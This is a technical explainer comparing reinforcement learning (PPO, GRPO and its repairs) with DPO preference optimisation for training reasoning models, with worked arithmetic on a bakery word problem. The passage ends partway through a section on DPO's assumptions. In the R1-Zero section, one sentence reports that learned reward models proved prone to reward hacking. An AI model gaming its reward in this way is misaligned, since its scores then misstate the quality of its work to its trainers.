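# Reinforcement learning and RL-free preference optimisation for reasoning models: which suits multi-step reasoning

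## Reasoning models and the three choices in training them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, sometimes at great length, before it gives an answer. Well-known examples are OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Developers pretrain a network on a very large body of text, usually show it worked examples, and then train it further on some signal of which answers are good. For this last stage, they choose between two families of methods. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL-free preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

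### Tokens, traces and the policy

Language models process text as tokens, which Manning's textbook chapter *Definitions & background* defines as words, subwords or characters. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program draws one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the action is the next token, so researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The probability that it answers a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

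Take a small problem. A bakery fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 20 rolls loose, and packs the rest into bags of 4 that cost 2 dollars each. How much do the bags bring in? A model might write:

1. 3 × 12 = 36 rolls baked.
2. 36 − 20 = 16 rolls left.
3. 16 ÷ 4 = 4 bags.
4. 4 × 2 = 8 dollars.

Those four lines are a reasoning trace, and the 8 is the final answer. Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt can also produce a trace that starts with 3 × 12 = 32, makes no further errors in calculating 12 rolls and 3 bags, and ends at 6 dollars. Each complete sampled response is called a rollout. The second rollout contains three correct calculations but a wrong answer, which is a problem for any method based only on the answer.

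Real traces can be far longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, later raised to 65,536, in the training of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. People call both the bakery sum and a trace of that length "multi-step reasoning", but a result from one may not carry over to the other.

In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, the trainer supplies prompts with approved responses and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those responses more probable. This teaches format and style with little compute, but the model learns only to imitate. DeepSeek's researchers argue that human-written solutions make poor targets for reasoning because they often leave out the checking and second thoughts. SFT also has no term in its objective that makes wrong answers less probable. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*,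 fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on correct solutions to school maths problems and found that its wrong solutions became more probable too. They suspect this partly explains why SFT on correct solutions reached 65.2% accuracy, while one round of training on both right and wrong solutions reached 73.1%.

Researchers often call the further training "alignment", but they define the term differently. In the narrower usage, which *Beyond RLHF* (2025) follows, alignment means using human preferences to improve qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it more broadly to mean getting a model to act on the user's intention, whether explicit (follow this instruction) or implicit (do not make things up). Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed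 Reasoning Language Models*, go further and write of aligning models "with reasoning standards". The broad sense is the useful one for reasoning models. In that sense, alignment is training a model towards what its trainers want, which includes correct answers, such as 8 for the bakery sum, as well as good conduct.

### The objective that both families start from

The textbook versions of RL and of preference optimisation begin with one formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as

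$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Training maximises the average reward $r$ of the policy's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy from the end of SFT. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

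The charge itself is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Trainers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and subtracting each response's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy. If training has made the correct bakery trace four times as probable as it was under the reference model, that trace contributes log 4, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.14, deducted from a reward of 1.

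The best policy under this objective is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Each response's probability is its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows with its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model solves the bakery problem in 20% of rollouts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then $\beta = 1$ raises the success rate to only about 40%, while $\beta = 0.1$ raises it above 99.9%. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability for any positive $\beta$.

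Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that drifts away from such text can get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also keeps responses varied, whereas maximising reward without it would collapse the policy onto a few high-reward responses.

The first reason is much weaker when a program checks the answer, since 8 is correct however strange the reasoning that led to it. Developers of reasoning models have therefore loosened the penalty. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on post-training, reports that the developers of GLM-5 and of Kimi K2 to K3 dropped the penalty altogether (Lambert, in *Lecture 10*). So "the same objective" describes the textbook forms of RL and preference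 optimisation, but it describes current practice less well. Developers using RL can set $\beta$ to zero and optimise only the reward, which the standard preference loss does not allow because $\beta$ and the reference model are built into it.

### Update rule, reward source, sample source

Anyone who runs this further training has to settle three things, and debates over "RL versus DPO" tend to run them together.

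One choice is the update rule, the calculation that turns feedback into weight changes. A policy-gradient method raises or lowers the probability of each rollout's tokens depending on how the rollout's score compares with the expected score. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the older standard. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) estimates the expected score from other responses to the same prompt. A preference loss uses a preference pair, two responses to the same prompt with one marked chosen and the other rejected, and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is the best-known example.

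Another choice is the source of the reward. A checker can compare the final answer with a known one or run a program against unit tests. This gives a verifiable reward, and RL on it is called RLVR. Where no checker exists, trainers can collect human comparisons and fit a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. RL on such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An AI judge can replace the human comparisons or score responses directly. Besta and colleagues seem right to exclude AI judgement from RLVR, even for mathematics, on the grounds that a model's opinion that a proof is sound is not an external check.

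The third choice is where the training responses come from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies this with $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. At $s = 1$, training is online, and every update uses fresh responses from the current policy. If the generator is never refreshed, training is offline and uses a fixed set of responses sampled beforehand. Values in between, such as 10 or 100, make training semi-online.

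Researchers habitually combine these choices in two packages: policy gradients with a checker and fresh samples, and DPO with human preferences and a fixed dataset. Even careful surveys group them this way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) treats online versus offline data as a separate axis, but its summary table lists PPO and GRPO as online and DPO as offline. A few pages later, it describes an iterative DPO that keeps sampling new responses. If a study compares the two packages and RL does better, the fresh samples may be the reason.

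The bakery problem shows how little ties the update rule to the reward. A checker gives the trace ending in 8 a score of 1 and the trace ending in 6 a score of 0. GRPO can use the two numbers as they are. DPO can use the same two traces as a preference pair, with the first chosen and the second rejected, and no person has expressed a preference about anything. Published work fills every combination:

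| Update rule | Reward from a checker | Reward from preference judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | *DeepSeek-R1*: GRPO on maths, code and logic, fresh samples | Ouyang and colleagues: PPO on a reward model fitted to human rankings, fresh samples |
| Preference loss | Pang and colleagues: DPO variant on right and wrong solutions, resampled each round | Rafailov and colleagues: DPO on human preference pairs, fixed samples |

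The four projects differ in too many other ways for their results to be comparable. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of up to 175 billion parameters to follow instructions, using demonstrations and rankings from a team of 40 contractors. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. It fits more than one cell in the top row because its final RL stage mixed in preference-based rewards for general requests, though only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem from their 70-billion-parameter model and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones by checking the final answers. Rafailov and colleagues worked on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, not reasoning, with models of at most 6 billion parameters.

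Lanchantin and colleagues come closest to a controlled version of the comparison in the table. They trained the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately with GRPO and DPO, using an answer checker for maths problems and a learned reward model for open-ended requests. They also varied the DPO training from offline to online.

Even in that study, the choices were not fully independent. DPO does not depend on how its responses were generated, so it can learn from old samples or from another model's. GRPO has no comparable justification for using stale samples, so Lanchantin and colleagues ran it only online, never on a fixed dataset. A preference loss also discards information. Their DPO runs kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from each batch and ignored the size of the difference between their scores. This matters less with right-or-wrong rewards, which have only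 two values. Neither method can learn from a prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, because DPO cannot form a pair and GRPO has no differences in score within the group.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled response to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. One sample per problem gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators take several and calculate the fraction that are correct. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per problem on its competition test and 16 on its broader maths test. Pang and colleagues instead generated one response per problem by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek avoided greedy decoding for long traces because it produced more repetition and less stable scores.

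Two other measures look similar and are more generous. Pass@k asks whether at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are right, Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, gives the estimate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that gets a problem right in 4 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of about 73%. Majority voting takes the most common final answer among many samples. It raised the score of Pang and colleagues' final model from 81.6% to 88.7% with no further training, a gain about as large as many reported differences between training methods. A majority-vote score from one paper therefore should not be compared directly with a pass@1 score from another.

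Most of the numbers come from three tests. GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), is a set of 8,500 school word problems much like the bakery one. Their standard solutions take between two and eight calculations, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, a harder collection that runs from level 1 to level 5. The sample comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which evaluated models on a representative subset of the MATH test problems. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a competition for strong secondary-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets 15 questions to be solved in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. That format suits an automatic checker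 and makes lucky guesses rare, but with only 15 questions, each one is worth almost seven percentage points.

How well a benchmark distinguishes between training methods depends on how strong the models are. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 79.8% on AIME 2024 in January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so MATH-500 can no longer separate a good training method from a slightly better one among strong models. It is still useful for comparing methods on small models, such as the Llama model that Lanchantin and colleagues started from, which solved 47.4% of the problems.

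## Reinforcement learning on checked answers

A checker can mark the bakery answer right or wrong, but the mark alone can't be used to adjust a model's weights $\theta$, because it can't be differentiated with respect to them. Policy-gradient methods solve this problem by working with the probability of a response instead of its text. PPO and GRPO both refine this approach.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

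Leave out the KL penalty for the moment, so that the aim is simply a high average reward. The gradient of that average is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable. It is a sum with one term per token. The trainer samples a response, runs the checker, and moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, only right answers change the weights, and wrong answers become rarer only because the probabilities have to sum to one.

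This is correct on average but noisy. Suppose the checker gave a reward of 101 for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one. The best policy and the expected gradient would stay the same, but every sampled response would be made much more likely, and random variation in which responses were sampled would obscure the useful difference of 1. Subtracting a baseline $b$, usually an estimate of the expected reward, reduces this noise. The result, $r - b$, is called the advantage and is used in place of $r$.

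Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not bias the gradient estimate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own outputs equals the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so this average is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by $b$. The baseline may depend on the prompt and the text so far, but not on the token being judged.

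The saving can be large. Take a toy policy with a single weight, which controls only whether the answer is right, and a success rate of 25%. Subtracting 0.25 from each reward cuts the variance of a one-sample gradient estimate from about 0.105 to 0.047. (The average reward is a convenient baseline, not always the best one. In the same toy policy it increases the variance once the success rate passes two thirds.)

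### PPO's ratio, clip and critic

Generating long responses takes time, so trainers prefer to get several updates from each batch. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, with one update each. By the last mini-batch, the policy had changed 15 times since generating the responses.

PPO, which dates from 2017, corrects for this with a ratio for each token,

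$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. PPO then maximises the following quantity, summed over tokens, where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage:

$$\min\big(\rho_t\, \hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.5 when the policy generated it, a positive advantage lets the updates raise that probability to 0.6. Above 0.6, the clipped term is constant and its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the updates stop lowering the probability at 0.4. Because the objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token with positive advantage still gets its full gradient if its probability has fallen to 0.3.

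The best clip range has to be found by experiment. DeepSeek used an extreme value, $\epsilon = 10$, for the first RL stage of R1. A token could become 11 times as probable before the clip took effect, and the lower limit was negative, so it never applied. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one risks instability.

PPO computes the advantage $\hat A_t$ using a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. A standard formula, generalised advantage estimation, blends the critic's later predictions with the actual reward, and a parameter $\lambda$ controls the blend. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token.

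It is hard for a critic to predict the final reward from part of a long reasoning trace, because the only reward comes at the end and a model that doubles back may contradict what it wrote earlier. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model with 2.4 billion active. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source code, but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$. A comparison that runs PPO at the default $\lambda$ may therefore understate how well PPO can perform.

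### GRPO and a group of eight

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the critic. Their method, GRPO, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and judges each one against the rest:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage. The rest of the objective is PPO's, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

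$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\;\tilde\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i\big)$$

Here $J_i$ is the contribution of response $i$, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $\tilde\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio after clipping.

PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss. DeepSeek's researchers suspect that PPO's method discourages long responses because the penalty accumulates with every token.

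Suppose a model tries the bakery problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right response gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages always sum to zero. In the trace that began with 3 × 12 = 32, every token gets −0.58, including those in the three correct calculations that followed.

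The group mean includes the response's own reward, which strictly breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response being scored, but the effect is trivial. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for a group of $G$ responses, $r_i - \mathrm{mean}$ is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage measured against the other responses alone. For a group of eight, this factor is 7/8, and a change in the learning rate can compensate for it.

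In a unanimous group, all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt contributes no gradient apart from any KL penalty. Bay and Yearick express this as part of a general identity. For right-or-wrong rewards with $k$ right answers in the group, and at the first update before any clipping, GRPO's contribution from one prompt is

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

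Here $\bar s_{+}$ and $\bar s_{-}$ are the average directions that make the right and the wrong responses more probable. The update raises the probability of right responses relative to wrong ones, much as DPO does with a pair. Its strength is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 when half the responses are right, 0.433 when two out of eight are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

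Unanimous groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, are common. With success rate $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $G = 8$, the probability is about 10% for a prompt that the model solves a quarter of the time, but 66% for one that it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, using solve rates from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each problem. On average, 44% of prompts would give no training signal at $G = 8$, and 17% still would give none at $G = 64$. The model got about 11% of the problems right every time or wrong every time in the 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick assume that no group size would help with these, although 64 failures do not prove that the model can never solve a problem.

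### From DeepSeekMath to R1-Zero

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a learned reward model scoring the responses instead of a checker, though the reward model's training labels came from checking answers. Shao and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which are useful gains, though on short solutions.

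R1-Zero followed a year later and was much larger, though in some ways simpler. DeepSeek started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped supervised fine-tuning. It used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score, based on answer matching or test cases, and a score for following the format. DeepSeek left out learned reward models, including any that score individual steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL. Each update used 32 questions with 16 responses apiece, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million responses.

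On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not reward length. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the token limit, so part of the late gain came from allowing longer responses.

RL on checked answers alone thus came within two points of the full R1 pipeline, which adds further rounds of fine-tuning and RL. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on a Chinese olympiad test, at 88.1% against 78.8%, but was far behind in competitive programming, with a Codeforces rating of 1,444 against 2,029. Its traces were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

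DeepSeek's researchers interpret the growing length of the model's responses as a sign that it is learning to check and reconsider its work. Liu and colleagues found a more mundane explanation for at least some of the growth.

### Repairs to the formula

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in the GRPO objective divides each response's contribution by its length. Any two wrong responses in the group of eight have the same advantage, −0.58, but if one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the longer one is penalised a tenth as much. Over many updates, the model comes to favour longer wrong answers. Among right answers, the same factor favours shorter ones. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's own formula does not contain it.

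Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), replaces $|y_i|$ with a constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, whereas under Dr. GRPO their growth slowed along with the reward. Wrong answers also became much shorter under Dr. GRPO, at similar accuracy. It is less certain how far this explains R1-Zero. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and shows no division by length, so DeepSeek's code may or may not have had the fault.

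The case against the standard deviation is weaker than the case against the length term. Dividing by a small $\sigma$ gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, uses a group split 7 to 1 as its example and concludes that nearly decided prompts end up with more influence than contested ones. For groups of eight, the arithmetic is as follows:

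| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO advantage (right / wrong) | Dr. GRPO advantage (right / wrong) | GRPO update strength ($\sigma$) | Dr. GRPO update strength ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
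| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one wrong answer in a 7-to-1 group gets a large advantage, but the whole group still produces a smaller update than an evenly split group. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows this gap without closing it, raising the ratio of the two updates from 0.44 under Dr. GRPO to 0.66 under GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contributed only 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

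The extra weight may help. In the same simulation, GRPO reached a 99% success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems, against 88% for Dr. GRPO. But the simulation represented each model as a single number per problem. Dr. GRPO also takes smaller steps, which may account for some of the difference. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a reduction in the advantage of up to nearly threefold for groups of eight and tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. Switching between the two methods without retuning the learning rate therefore changes both the weighting of problems and the step size.

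*DAPO* (2025) keeps the standard deviation but changes the length normalisation and the clip. It divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response. It also gives the clip separate lower and upper limits. With a symmetric $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the clip lets a token with a probability of 50% rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, which makes it hard for the policy to learn to use rare tokens. Raising the upper limit gives these tokens more room to rise and, according to *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), helps to prevent entropy collapse.

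DAPO discards unanimous groups, those whose responses are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the amount of signal per update steady, but generating the discarded responses still takes time. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this version learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

DAPO also penalises overlong responses, but papers differ on the purpose of this penalty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid wasting time on very long samples, while *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* says it reduces noise in the reward from responses that hit the token limit. The penalty plausibly does both.

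The group mean is still an imperfect baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that once unanimous groups drop out, the estimated advantage is biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it. For example, if a prompt has a 5% success rate, the groups of eight that survive must contain at least one right answer, so on average about 15% of their answers are right. The baseline is then about three times the true success rate, and the rare right answer earns less credit than it should.

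Later recipes have adopted some of these repairs. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in discarding unanimous groups, averaging at the token level and removing the KL penalty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm. So "GRPO" in a recent paper often means a repaired version, and a comparison with DPO should state which version was used.

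### New abilities or more reliable ones

When every response to a prompt fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so RLVR may only make a model more consistent at what it could already do occasionally. The first evidence came from the paper that introduced GRPO. Shao and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter model before and after RL and found that it improved under majority voting but not on pass@k. Training had made correct answers more common among the model's responses without enabling it to solve new problems. They thought this might be because they had used a basic sampling method and only questions from the earlier instruction tuning.

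Liu and colleagues added support for this position. They gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "wait" and "Aha" and checked its work. R1-Zero showed these behaviours more often, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

They also showed that a poor prompt can inflate the apparent gain from RL. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five maths benchmarks when given the bare question and 7.9% with R1's template. After RL, it could reach about 40% with either prompt, a gain of seven points from the bare-question score and 32 from the template score. In another run, with Qwen's own template, training on easy GSM8K questions nearly doubled accuracy on the harder tests, which is difficult to explain as new mathematical knowledge.

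DeepSeek's researchers, by contrast, describe novel reasoning abilities emerging from RL. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME does not show whether these abilities are new, because they do not report how many of those problems the base model could solve in, say, a thousand attempts.

In a cleaner test, Wang and colleagues generated logic puzzles in which the model must pick the one statement that follows from a set of facts. They controlled each proof's depth, meaning the number of steps it needed. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of depth, with an exponent ranging from 1.05 for plain if-then rules to 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the training in the simplest case and multiplied it by about six in the hardest. Training worked at every depth they tried. It also raised average accuracy on eight maths and general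 reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points.

The puzzles are multiple choice, so even a guess sometimes earns a reward and RL always has something to amplify. The base model may also have been able to make each inference already, with RL teaching it only to string them together without error. Over long chains of reasoning, however, more reliable steps can look like a new ability at the level of the whole proof. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step proof without error in about 0.6% of attempts, compared with 37% at 99% per step. Short benchmarks such as GSM8K are poorly suited to detecting this effect.

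## Preference optimisation without reinforcement learning

DPO defines a loss on preference pairs, such as the bakery traces that end in 8 and in 6. Trainers can minimise this loss much as they do in supervised fine-tuning, with no critic and no need to sample responses during training. The loss follows in a few steps of algebra from the same KL-penalised objective that RL uses.

### From the best policy to a loss

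The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, and so is the reward, so both fit under one expectation. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, divides that expectation by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability, reweighted by reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum,

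$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

makes it one. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

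Nobody can compute this directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues get around the problem by solving the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

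This holds in the earlier bakery example, where $\beta = 1$ raised the success rate from 20% to about 40% and $Z = 0.2e + 0.8 \approx 1.34$. Each right response became 2.02 times as probable, and adding $\log Z \approx 0.30$ to $\log 2.02 \approx 0.70$ recovers its reward of 1. Each wrong response became 0.74 times as probable, and the same calculation gives its reward, −0.30 + 0.30 = 0.

The next ingredient is a model of how rewards produce preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

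$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction, which removes the need to compute the intractable sum $Z(x)$.

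What remains depends only on the policy and the reference model. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, and putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the trainer looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

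Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. They also show that, under mild assumptions, each such family of rewards includes one that is $\beta$ times a log-ratio.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose that partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen bakery trace and −3 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen trace about 7.4 times its probability under the reference model, and the rejected trace about a twentieth of its. The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy matched the reference model and the margin was zero.

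The gradient shows what the next update does with this pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}, \qquad w = \sigma(-\text{margin})$$

Each step adjusts the model's parameters to make the chosen trace more probable and the rejected one less so. At a margin of 0.5, the weight $w$ is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, down from 0.5 at the start. It would be 0.62 if the margin were −0.5, with the policy favouring the wrong trace. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

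The DPO paper's first experiment used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier rather than a person labelling which of two continuations was better. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. On summaries of forum posts, with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged DPO's output better than a human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Neither task tests multi-step reasoning.

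### Premises that long reasoning strains

The algebra is exact but relies on some assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The pairs must cover the responses that the trained policy will write, and there must be enough of them to estimate the preferences accurately. The judge should also compare the same text whose probability enters the loss.

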